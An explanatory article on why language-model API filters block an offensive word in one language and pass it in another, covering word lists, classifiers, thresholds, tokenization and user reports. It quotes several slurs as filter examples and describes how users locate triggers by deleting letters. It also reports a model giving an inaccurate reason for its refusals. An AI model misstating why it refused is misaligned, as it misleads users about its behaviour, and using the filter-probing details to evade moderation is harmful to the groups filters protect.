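# Why language-model APIs block an offensive word in one language and accept it in another

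## What a block is and where it happens in a request

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most businesses that use one buy access from the company that runs it, the provider, through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends the provider a text, called the prompt, and gets the model's output back. Dictionary apps, translation tools and customer-service chatbots often work this way, and their users may not know which model produces the answers.

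API providers use filters, which are checks outside the language model that can stop a prompt or an output. A block is a filter's decision to stop one. Some filters compare the text with a word list, which is a list of banned strings. Others use a classifier, a trained model that scores text for a category such as hate speech, and block any text whose score reaches a set threshold. The language model itself has also learned in training to decline some requests, and a reply that does so is a refusal.

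These checks work unevenly across languages. A filter may stop an English slur but let its Tamil counterpart through, or stop an ordinary Spanish word that looks like an English insult. Explaining such a case requires knowing which check stopped the text.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a reader finds an unfamiliar word in a novel and types "What does this word mean, and who does it insult?" into a language-learning app, followed by the word. The question is harmless even if the word is offensive.

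The app adds some instructions of its own and sends everything to the API, which first checks the prompt. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, a set of classifiers looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the prompt falls into one of these categories at a severity that the settings filter out, the call fails and the app receives an error code (HTTP 400, "bad request") instead of an answer. Qwen Cloud, Alibaba's service for its Qwen models, returns the same code with a message that the input "may contain inappropriate content". The reader of the novel probably sees neither the code nor the message. Qwen Cloud advises developers not to show users raw errors, so an app that follows this advice shows something like "Sorry, please try another question".

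If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which may explain the word or decline to discuss slurs. The API returns a refusal as ordinary text with a success code, without any indication to the app that the request has failed.

The model's answer then goes through the output check. A good answer to this question names the insulted group and often repeats the word, so a filter can rate it as worse than the question. When Azure blocks an output, the app usually gets a success code, no text, and a field that gives the content filter as the reason. If the app displays the answer as it arrives, the reader may see only half a definition. Other providers report blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a Gemini API request fails with an error whether the filter stopped the input or the response.

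Not every request goes through both checks. By default, Google turns off its adjustable filters, including the one for hate speech, for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and relies on the model's own training for most cases. Only protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, always stay on. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without it. A slur that got through once may therefore never have reached a working filter.

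Developers who use the API can also block text themselves. OpenAI offers a moderation tool that scores text for harassment, hate and other categories but does not block it, and advises developers in its guide to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. A developer who instead discards every flagged text adds a second filter to the provider's. OpenAI also warns in the guide that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

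### Blocks, refusals and actions against accounts

Providers do not use "block" and "refusal" consistently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of "refusal": a classifier stops the response, the API returns an error because the input fails a validation check, or the model itself declines in ordinary text. Only the last is a refusal in the sense defined above. An explanation of a block may not apply to a refusal, because blocks reflect a word list or a classifier, while refusals reflect the model's training.

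Researchers often count worded refusals and error codes together. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and counted both as refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. GPT-4.1 refused only in words, while GPT-5 sometimes returned an error that OpenAI's documentation did not list. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, often returned the error "Content Exists Risk". English prompts to DeepSeek sometimes drew a worded refusal with an apology, while Chinese prompts drew an error code. A reader who compared only the apologies would conclude that DeepSeek was more permissive in Chinese.

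Models sometimes withhold information without any sign that they have done so. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models about political figures. They separated "hard" censorship, meaning refusals, error messages and canned denials, from "soft" censorship, in which the model answers but omits or plays down something important. In the example of the novel, soft censorship would be a definition that calls the word "rude" without saying whom it insults.

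Unlike all of these, an action against an account stops the customer and not just one request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually beyond seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI currently blocks individual users for requests about risky biology and chemistry, not for slurs. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the whole account, so a lexicographer who sends thousands of insults has more reason to worry than a reader who sends one.

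Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of violations. The reason for losing access can be unclear to the people affected. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how 60 employees of the company Belo lost access after a vague message about usage policy. A single stopped request doesn't necessarily imply an accusation. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of one of these checks does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

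### What "the same word" can mean

People who complain that an API blocks a word in one language but accepts "the same word" in another may be describing any of three situations.

The first is one spelling with two meanings. The Spanish word "negro" is the ordinary word for the colour black, but it is spelled the same as an English word that is now offensive. If a filter blocks a Spanish sentence about a black cat, it probably matched the string regardless of language, or gave the string more weight than the words around it.

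Other complaints concern two different words with a similar meaning and force, such as an English slur and the Tamil slur for the same group. Spelling doesn't explain the difference in these cases. The Tamil word passes unless somebody has put it on a list or a classifier has seen enough examples of it in training. But two words that a dictionary gives as equivalents may differ a good deal in force. If one is a schoolyard tease and the other a threat, treating them differently might be correct, and only people who know both languages well can judge.

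The last situation is a whole sentence and its translation. This comes closest to a controlled experiment, since the content is supposed to stay fixed while the language changes. If the results differ, either the filter or model handles the two languages differently or the translation altered the text. To guard against altered text, Dai and colleagues had an author fluent in both languages spot-check their machine translations into Chinese. The risk is modest for encyclopedia articles but larger for insults, because a translation tool may soften a slur or replace it with a neutral name for the group. The tester then compares an insult with a polite sentence. Even with a faithful translation, the tester can't tell from this comparison whether the slur or the rest of the sentence caused the difference.

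### False positives, misses, and the mention of a word

A false positive is harmless text that a system blocks, flags or refuses. In a post on Microsoft's support forum titled *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer described a case involving a French instruction that told a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal "you". Azure's filter stopped the output and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". This is one developer's account, and the label does not show which words raised the score.

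A miss is harmful text that passes. The Tamil slur that gets through is a miss if its author used it to insult someone, but text can be harmful without a slur. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence from a research dataset that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is plainly racist, though it contains no banned word and names no group. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found both kinds of error in all of them. The errors often affected the same minorities, as the services missed veiled hate against them and also flagged harmless text about them.

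Many false positives come from confusing the use of a word with its mention, a distinction philosophers of language have studied for almost a century. People use a word when they speak with its ordinary meaning, and mention it when they quote it or talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. The question about the novel is a mention. So is a court filing that quotes a threat, a newspaper report on a racist chant, or counter-speech (a reply that condemns hateful speech) that repeats the phrase it rejects.

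A word list matches a slur whether the writer is quoting it or using it as an insult. A classifier can also consider context such as quotation marks, but these are not always reliable. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people writing informally online often leave them out, and anyone can put a slur in quotation marks and send it to the person it insults.

Both kinds of error are more likely in a regional language, meaning one with many speakers in one region but little safety training data, such as Tamil or Zulu. The term describes how much data a filter's developers had and has little to do with the language's size. Tamil, for example, has tens of millions of speakers.

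### Why providers filter and why they keep the details back

Providers block content partly to comply with the law. Chinese rules require that generated content reflect "core socialist values", as Dai and colleagues note, and a provider that sells in several countries has to satisfy several governments. Providers also block content to prevent abuse. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists misinformation, hate speech and other misuse as harms the company expects from new products, and acknowledges that its filters sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

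Filters also protect the people whom hateful text targets. Hartmann and colleagues link hate speech to exclusion, discrimination and violence, and argue that a service that misses attacks on one group leaves that group less safe than others. OpenAI's definition of hate covers race, religion, nationality, disability and caste, among other things, and makes no exception for language. So when a caste insult in Tamil passes OpenAI's moderation tool, the tool has failed to detect something the policy already covers.

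Providers presumably worry about their reputation too, though the evidence is thin. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared chat websites with APIs and found that the websites, where the public can see the answers, moderate more strictly. Lantern, which summarises the study, interprets this as a way of managing reputational risk. But in Lantern's figures, Gemini's gap was sevenfold for sexuality, and there was no gap for hate speech. The study used 100 statements spread over five topics, so it cannot settle much about slurs.

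The obvious motive for secrecy is that a published word list would show people exactly which spellings to avoid. The providers' documents suggest that they think about evasion in this way. Qwen Cloud recommends limiting how many requests each user can send, partly to stop people from "probing for moderation boundaries". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the company charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Neither document gives evasion as a reason for withholding a list of slurs, so this motive remains an inference. Secrecy also makes it easier for providers to change a filter without notice and to avoid arguments about individual entries.

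Hartmann and colleagues looked for the model type and version behind the five services they audited and found neither for most of them. This lack of information hurts honest users. A customer whose dictionary app fails on a Zulu word cannot look up whether anyone tested the filter in Zulu.

### What outsiders can infer

Usually the customer sees an error and has to guess the cause. Microsoft applies classifiers, word lists and other controls to its Azure models by default, so a blocked prompt alone does not show which of them blocked it. For Google's cloud platform, *Safety and content filters* lists "unspecified" and "other" among the possible reasons for a blocked prompt, and notes under "other" that the service does not support all languages. A customer who gets "other" for a Zulu prompt cannot tell whether the filter blocked the word or the service could not handle the language.

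The wording of an error message can also mislead. Some users of Anthropic's Claude receive the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, this generally comes from efforts to stop the model from reproducing existing material, not from offensive language, though users might reasonably assume otherwise.

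A model's own explanation is not much more reliable as evidence. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals, yet it repeated many longer texts. When the researchers shortened the texts and tried again, it still refused some of them as too long.

Outsiders can test for the cause by changing the word in a sentence, or the language the same word appears in, and seeing when the result changes. Such tests can narrow down the cause, but they go out of date. Dai and colleagues repeated theirs every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1's refusals on topics related to Israel rise sharply in August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI.

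## How word lists match banned strings

A word list is the simplest kind of filter, and the only one whose results a reader can work out by hand. The program compares characters with no information about a word's meaning and often none about its language. This would explain most of the errors that users attribute to lists.

Matching usually starts with normalisation, which removes differences that the list's owner considers irrelevant. The program turns capitals into small letters and may drop punctuation or accents. Google's Discovery Engine service lets customers define banned phrases and offers a setting that ignores accents, so that "cafe" also matches "café". In Spanish, the same setting would turn "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a list that bans "ano" would also block any sentence containing "año".

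The program then compares the text with the list in one of two main ways. In substring matching, it searches for each banned string anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. In whole-word matching, the string counts only if it stands alone, with a space or punctuation mark on either side. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience v1beta API* lists both methods as options, along with regular expressions, patterns that can cover several spellings in one entry. A help page from the chatbot company Ingenious.ai, *Denied words*, illustrates whole-word matching with the entry "crypto", which matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography".

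With either method, a single match is enough for a block, whatever else the text contains.

### A three-word list applied to six harmless texts

Suppose a developer bans three strings because they are offensive in English: "kike" (a slur for Jews), "negro" and "dick". The program ignores capitalization. None of the texts below is offensive.

| Text | Language and meaning | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
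|---|---|---|---|
| kikerülhet | Hungarian, "can avoid" | Block | Pass |
| El gato negro | Spanish, "the black cat" (male) | Block | Block |
| La gata negra | Spanish, "the black cat" (female) | Pass | Pass |
| Das Buch ist dick | German, "the book is thick" | Block | Block |
| Ein dickes Buch | German, "a thick book" | Block | Pass |
| Montenegro | The country, in several languages | Block | Pass |

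Substring matching blocks five of the six texts and whole-word matching blocks two. Whole-word matching accepts longer words that happen to contain a banned string, but it still blocks harmless words spelled exactly like one. Grammar can also change the result. The Spanish result depends on the sex of the cat, and under whole-word matching the German one depends on where the adjective stands in the sentence.

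Developers still have reasons to choose substring matching. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes WordFilter, a list that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts. WordFilter matches substrings because these accounts generate unpredictable text, in which an insult may appear inside a compound or an invented word. It also blocks "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe. Choosing between substring and whole-word matching is harder in German or Hungarian, where writers routinely join words together and whole-word matching would miss a slur inside a compound.

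Some languages don't put spaces between words. DeepL, a translation company, masks profanity in its live transcripts with asterisks and warns that the masking sometimes covers neighbouring words. This is more likely in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, because the software can't always identify where the offensive term begins and ends.

### The Hungarian, Spanish and German cases

The three banned strings in the example come from real complaints. The Hungarian complaint is an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *Detected racial slurs inside legit words*. A user had submitted a Hungarian text and received a warning that the prompt might violate OpenAI's content policy. The user traced the warning to "kikerülhet" by shortening the text, and then to the word's first four letters by deleting one letter at a time.

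This is good evidence that those letters mattered, but not for the author's assumption that a list was responsible. The thread contains no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI's moderation tool produces scores, and a classifier that processes long words in fragments could respond to the same four letters. Simple substring matching would also have caused problems much more widely, because the everyday Hungarian word "kiket" (the plural of "whom") starts with the same letters.

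The evidence of a list is stronger for "negro", because users received an error code that refers to one. In *HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* (TomToms55, 2024), a GitHub discussion about Google's Gemini, the user kripper wrote on 10 November 2024 that Gemini Pro was blocking every prompt containing the word. The user later gave the place name "Río Negro" as an example, and had already turned off the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content.

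Two days after the first complaint, another user, Linguiniotta, described a similar problem when using Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate a lesson plan into Filipino. The plan teaches Spanish greetings, colours and numbers to children aged five to seven. The API returned the code BLOCKLIST and no translation. In AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, the translation stopped after "morado" (purple). The next colours in the lesson were pink, white and "negro" (black).

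Mark Daoust, a collaborator on the project, replied that Gemini has two sets of safety checks and that customers can control only one. BLOCKLIST belongs to the other, which explained why changing the settings had no effect. Daoust didn't confirm that "negro" was on the list or announce a correction.

Linguiniotta also posted the lesson plan on Google's developer forum, in *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*. A member there suggested that the plan would work without the colour after "blanco" (white), and linked to an earlier complaint that Gemini 1.5 Pro censored the Spanish and Portuguese word for black, which Portuguese speakers need for "buraco negro" (black hole). The member said Google had not yet taken corrective action. Nobody in the thread reported retrying without the word, so the lesson plan is weaker evidence than kripper's account of prompts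 that failed whenever they contained the word.

An odder report from the previous month may have the same cause. In *Unexpected behavior with some Spanish prompts than finish reason is OTHER* (mdarino, 2024), a developer asked Gemini 1.5 Flash in Spanish to list the ingredients of various menu items. The requests for coffee with milk and a shrimp pizza worked, but those for tea with milk and a Mexican pizza with beans failed. The tea request also worked when the developer wrote it in English but left the drink's name in Spanish.

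The answers to these prompts might contain words that resemble an insult, though the prompts themselves don't. A Spanish list of ingredients for tea with milk could easily include "té negro" (black tea), and one for the Mexican pizza "frijoles negros" (black beans). An English answer would have "black tea" instead. This explanation is a guess, since nobody in the thread proposed it and the error code was the vague OTHER, not BLOCKLIST. The person handling the report passed it to an internal team without giving a cause.

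The German case involves speech recognition, not a language model. On 4 July, Julian (2024) complained in *Azure AI Speech content filter* that Microsoft's transcription service treated "dick", the ordinary German word for "thick" or "fat", as offensive even with the language set to German. Microsoft deleted the only answer for violating its code of conduct, so the thread offers no fix.

A partial fix probably existed. In *list of banned or inappropriate words on speech to text*, a thread from a year earlier on the same forum, a moderator had told the user danielllll32 (2023) that the service could mask profanity, remove it or show it unchanged. The last setting might have restored Julian's missing words, but Microsoft reserves the right to withhold any word it considers inappropriate, whatever setting the customer chooses.

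Users sometimes suspect a word list when the evidence suggests another cause. In *Gemini Stop responding when certain Korean word*, SangYeon_Lee reported that the API stopped responding to a Korean phrase meaning "sharing or" and to a personal name. Another forum member reproduced the problem with the safety settings off. The phrase can also be a name, and Google checks responses for personal information with a filter that customers can't adjust. Privacy is therefore at least as plausible a reason as offensiveness.

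In another thread, *Latin language generation seems to be censored?*, monsterslayer complained that Gemini stopped after a few words of Latin. Other users found that it could translate Latin into English, and ancient Greek in both directions. One guessed that Google had put all of Latin on a blocklist. Users later reported that Gemini 1.5 no longer had the problem, but nobody learned what had caused it.

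### Why a list made for English misses other languages

Word lists often miss offensive words in regional languages because nobody entered them. The ready-made list that Microsoft offers to Azure customers is labelled "Profanity blocklist (English)". For Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service for checking text, a forum moderator told Sadiq (2025) that there was no default list. Azure customers who want a list to catch Tamil slurs therefore have to add the words themselves.

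Customers have noticed such gaps, though their reports rarely identify the filter responsible. sokratesli (2023) wrote in *Profanity moderator in different languages* that sentences that failed a Microsoft moderation check in English passed when translated into German, French, Spanish and Italian, but gave no examples. henry_coding101 (January 2025) reported in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* that the filter did not detect a Cantonese word for a form of self-harm, and was considering a custom list to fix this.

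Adding words to a word list is harder in some languages than in English, where a noun has few forms. Tamil marks plurals and grammatical cases with endings that can change the end of the word. In Latin letters, "puttakam" (book) becomes "puttakangal" (books) and "puttakattil" (in the book). Neither longer form contains "puttakam", so even substring matching would miss them.

In Zulu, the beginning of a noun changes in the plural, so "umuntu" (person) becomes "abantu" (people). A developer could cover both forms by entering only the shared part, "ntu", but entries that short often match unrelated words too. With substring matching, "ntu" would also block the English words "century" and "adventure".

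Many people also write one language in more than one script. Serbian has both a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet. Tamil and Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters, and spellings vary because few people follow a fixed standard. The Tamil word for "thanks" may appear as "nandri" or "nanri", which are different strings, and neither matches the word in Tamil script. In code-mixed text, which combines two languages in one message, a writer may put a Tamil ending on an English word. Cantonese writers can choose among several characters for some common verbs. These variations all occur in ordinary writing by people who aren't trying to hide anything.

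Grammatical forms and spelling variants multiply the entries a word list needs. Tamil has eight cases in traditional grammar, so a noun has about 16 forms across singular and plural. If people write each form in Tamil script and in three Latin spellings, a complete list needs 64 entries for one insult. Microsoft allows 10,000 entries in a custom list, enough for about 156 such words. Regular expressions can reduce the number of entries considerably, but somebody who knows the language has to write them.

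Somebody also has to choose the words on the list. Veale describes HateBase, an online collection of hateful terms sorted by place and severity, which let developers adapt a filter to a region. Its maintainers retired it in 2022. Such collections still depend on individual judgements, and Veale objects to HateBase rating "kraut" as offensive as "Nazi".

### Where providers still use lists

Google's current Gemini API documentation includes "blocklist" among the error codes for blocked input, separately from the filters that customers can adjust. According to Google Cloud's *Enum GenerateContentResponse.PromptFeedback.BlockedReason (1.5.0)*, the code refers to terms from a "terminology blocklist". Google therefore still has a code for list matches, but customers can't tell from it which words are on the list, which languages it covers, or how often it blocks anything. The tables on Google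 Cloud's safety filters page omit the code.

In *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`?*, a user described getting this code when Gemini 1.5 Pro transcribed legal documents on sensitive subjects, and asked whether Google published the list. The only reply suggested instructing the model to censor explicit language itself, which might prevent the block but would make the transcripts inaccurate.

Azure's API can return separate results for the profanity list, the customer's own lists and the classifiers that rate hate or violence, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*. A developer who sees a match on the profanity list and a "safe" rating for hate knows to check the list rather than the classifier. When a customer's own list matches, Azure also returns that list's name.

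*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 study of five chat services by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, found that the services still rely on older blocking methods outside the model and block inputs very consistently.

### The case for lists

Word lists are fast because standard algorithms can check a text against every entry in a single pass. Checking 10,000 entries takes little longer than checking ten, and it takes almost no computation compared with running a language model. Lists are also quick to update. A new entry on an Azure custom list takes effect in about five minutes, which helps when an insult suddenly becomes popular.

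The other great advantage of word lists is that they always treat the same text the same way. If the developer of a children's app bans a word, the app won't display it in that spelling, however a user phrases the request. Training a model to avoid the word doesn't guarantee this. Veale, who is mostly critical of lists, recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated racist abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Veale concludes that any program that learns from its users should have a list, since even a crude one would have caught the slurs.

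A list that wrongly blocks "Río Negro" will do so every time, for every customer, but the error is easy to find by experiment, such as by deleting letters, as in the Hungarian post. A list can also leave out words that matter only in combination. WordFilter omits ordinary vulgar terms because Kazemi wanted to prevent hate speech rather than bad taste, so it passes a sentence that calls all members of an ethnic group something vulgar.

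Veale thinks short word lists achieve little and long ones block too much. His example is a Coca-Cola campaign from 2016 that let people add text to animated images. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the campaign's filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".

Errors like these are easier to correct in a list than in a classifier, because the owner can read every entry and delete the bad ones. But reading the entries isn't enough. "Kike" looks like a sensible entry to an English speaker, and the problem appears only when somebody compares it with Hungarian vocabulary. A provider could do this easily by running its list over dictionaries of other languages before release, much as Bogost did from outside.

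Customers who might spot the mistake usually can't see the list, so a Hungarian speaker has to discover a bad entry by triggering it. Veale, too, attributes the secrecy to fear of evasion.

Some of the errors are easy to fix. Whole-word matching would let "kikerülhet" through, if a word list blocked it. For "dick" and "negro", the filter needs a separate list for each language, as Julian expected when he set the speech service to German. This works as long as the language is known and the text stays in it. The lesson plan that Gemini failed to translate into Filipino was an English text about Spanish words. The English list would block the Spanish word for black, and the Spanish list would let through the English insult with the same spelling. To treat both correctly, the filter would have to consider the surrounding words.

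## How classifiers score a text and apply a threshold

A classifier can take the words around a slur into account because it learns from whole texts. Its developers collect thousands of examples, each with a label such as "hateful" or "harmless". For each example, the training program compares the classifier's score with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the classifier can score new texts.

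Engineers often write the score of a text x as s(x), usually a number between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the text if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. In *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French company Mistral gives the example of a text that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm. The developer has set both thresholds at 0.1, so the filter blocks the text because of its score for sexual content. With a threshold of 0.5, the same text would have passed.

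A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless text. Mistral sets its standard thresholds where they work best on an internal test set, but doesn't state which languages that set contains. If most of the test set is in English, the thresholds mainly suit English.

### How one word can dominate a score

A classifier for chat messages in the online game World of Tanks makes the influence of single words easy to see. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, combined neural networks with some simple word statistics. For each word w and each class of message c, such as hate, they calculated

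P(c | w) = n(w, c) / n(w)

Here n(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and n(w, c) is the number of those messages that belong to class c. If a slur appears in 20 messages and all 20 are labeled "hate", the result is 1. Guragain and colleagues found this value for slurs against identity groups.

The number is correct for the game's chat. But tank players rarely discuss where a slur comes from, so the data contains no harmless examples of it. A system that relied on this number would also classify a dictionary entry for the slur as hate.

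Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which combine information from the whole text, but they can learn only the distinctions that their training examples contain. If a slur appears in those examples only as abuse, the word alone predicts the label, so training doesn't teach the network to distinguish quoting the slur from using it.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite earlier results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Four classifiers correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. All three disclose ties to a company that develops competing detection methods, but other researchers produced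 the HateCheck results.

Ordinary words can have the same effect. "Kill that Tiger" is a normal request in World of Tanks, where a Tiger is a tank. Guragain and colleagues tested a classifier already trained on toxic comments from elsewhere, and it scored much lower than a general language model without that training (0.32 against 0.54, where 1 is perfect). They retrained only the last part of the toxicity classifier, which may explain some of the gap.

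The name of a group can also raise a score. As a partial remedy, OpenAI generated 69,000 training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as "black blanket". A classifier trained on such pairs has to learn that the word "black" alone is not enough for a high score.

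The extra sentences raised an earlier model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is a perfect score. AUPRC combines, across all possible thresholds, how much of the flagged text is really harmful and how much of the harmful text gets flagged. OpenAI doesn't report whether the improvement carried over to a Spanish phrase such as "manta negra" (black blanket).

### Why equivalent slurs get different scores

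The most obvious reason is unequal training data. Guragain and colleagues let a word's statistic override the neural networks only if the word appeared in at least five training messages. If an English slur appears in 40 hateful messages and its Tamil counterpart in three, the statistic is 1 for both, but only the English word can override the networks. A neural network has no fixed minimum, but it also learns little from three examples.

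In the gaming data, only 6.9% of all messages included Cyrillic letters, but 22.6% of the hateful ones did. Both neural networks still classified some profanity in Cyrillic and other non-Latin scripts as harmless, even though one had been trained on text in 100 languages. The researchers therefore added a list of offensive words in Russian, Polish, Turkish, Hungarian and other languages. Although word lists have faults, this one made up for gaps in what the classifiers had learned.

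OpenAI collects training examples partly from real use of its services and has experts label some of them. This method presumably yields the most examples in the languages customers use most, so the gap between languages may persist even as the total number of examples grows.

#### Labels translated from English

Developers who lack labelled examples in a language often translate English ones and keep the labels. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used this method to produce 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. They used the examples to train a guard model, a language model that judges whether a prompt or reply is safe.

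The process needed no human translators. A language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another adapted them. A request for a joke about Jews, for example, became a request for one about Sikhs in the version for India. Google Translate then translated the examples. To catch errors, the researchers had each example translated back into English and discarded it if an English guard model labeled it differently from the original.

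This check prevents many wrong labels, but it may also remove the examples most useful for training a classifier. If Google Translate turns an English slur into a mild Hindi word, the return translation is mild too, and the check rightly discards the text. If the Hindi slur is correct but the translation back into English softens it, the check discards a good example, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they lost usable data this way. In both cases, the training set lacks the Hindi slur. Insults with no English equivalent are also unlikely to appear, because every text is translated from English.

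*PolyGuard* (2025) describes another guard model, which covers 17 languages and also relies on translated English data. The paper warns that automatic translation can change how toxic a text is. The model leaves out low-resource languages because available models could not translate into them well enough. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model trained on data translated into 13 widely used languages. It relies on similarities between languages to cover 100, so it was trained without labelled examples in most of them.

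A classifier can give a Tamil slur a high score even if nobody labelled a Tamil example. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages. Its developers measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would get 0.5. OmniTOX averaged 0.86, and a version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82 across 30 languages.

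But the average can hide languages in which this fails. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods effective in English routinely do worse in languages with little data or many word forms. AUC measures only whether toxic texts score higher than harmless ones, so a classifier can have a good AUC in Tamil and still give every Tamil slur a score below the threshold.

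#### Words split into unfamiliar pieces

Language models, and the classifiers built on them, usually process text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary based on strings that were frequent in a large collection of text, so a common English word is often a single token. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many.

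If an English slur is one token, the classifier can associate that token directly with abuse. An Odia slur may consist of many short tokens that also occur in harmless words, so the classifier has to learn the combination, usually from fewer examples.

Small changes in spelling make this harder. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) is typed with a spacing error, and the tokenizer of one of Meta's Llama models splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which have little to do with the original words. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), researchers working on low-resource languages reported that standard tokenizers cut long words in the wrong places. They also described social media users who stretch "Amma" (mother) into "Aammaa", sometimes affectionately and sometimes as part of a slur against women.

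None of these three works measured how splitting a slur changes its score. Splitting is a plausible cause of misses, but a single missed word isn't enough to tell whether the tokenizer was responsible. Splitting could also cause false positives, possibly including the Hungarian "kikerülhet", if a harmless word contains the same pieces as a slur.

### When the same score means different things

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the true chance of harm, so that about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are harmful. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced that the scores of its current moderation model reflect this chance more accurately than before. A post on the company's forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, explains that a threshold developers choose for one model should therefore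 work in much the same way with the next.

A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for individual languages. Suppose 100 Spanish texts and 100 Tamil texts all score 0.6, and 40 of the Spanish texts and 80 of the Tamil texts are harmful. Overall, 60% of the texts are harmful, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated, but its scores are too high for Spanish and too low for Tamil.

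Sabadin and colleagues found large differences of this kind in an open toxicity classifier that flags texts at a score of 0.5. They tested it on harmless sentences in 11 languages, including counter-speech and neutral mentions of minorities, chosen because they resemble hate speech. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences separately for each language, so some of the difference may come from the sentences themselves.

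The classifier's listed training languages did not include Portuguese, Dutch or Polish. It gave high scores to Portuguese text but flagged the smallest shares of harmless sentences in Dutch and Polish. Missing training data can apparently push scores in either direction.

### An invented example with one threshold

The invented scores in the following table show how a single classifier could score Spanish and Tamil versions of the same six texts differently.

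| Text | Harmful? | Spanish score | Tamil score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather report | No | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A sentence about a black cat | No | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A dictionary entry for a slur | No | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| An insult without a slur | Yes | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A slur aimed at the reader | Yes | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| A threat against a religious group | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.50 for both languages, the filter blocks all three harmful texts in Spanish, but also two harmless ones, the sentence about the cat and the dictionary entry. In Tamil it blocks only the threat. Users would complain that the filter is too strict in Spanish and barely works in Tamil.

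With a separate threshold for each language, the filter can use 0.70 for Spanish, which passes all three harmless texts and blocks all three harmful ones. Lowering the Tamil threshold to 0.35 also helps, because the filter then blocks the slur and still passes the dictionary entry.

The Tamil insult without a slur still gets through. To catch it, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.20, and the filter would then block the dictionary entry, which scores 0.30. No Tamil threshold gets all six texts right because the classifier scores a harmless text higher than a harmful one, so the developer would need a better classifier to fix this.

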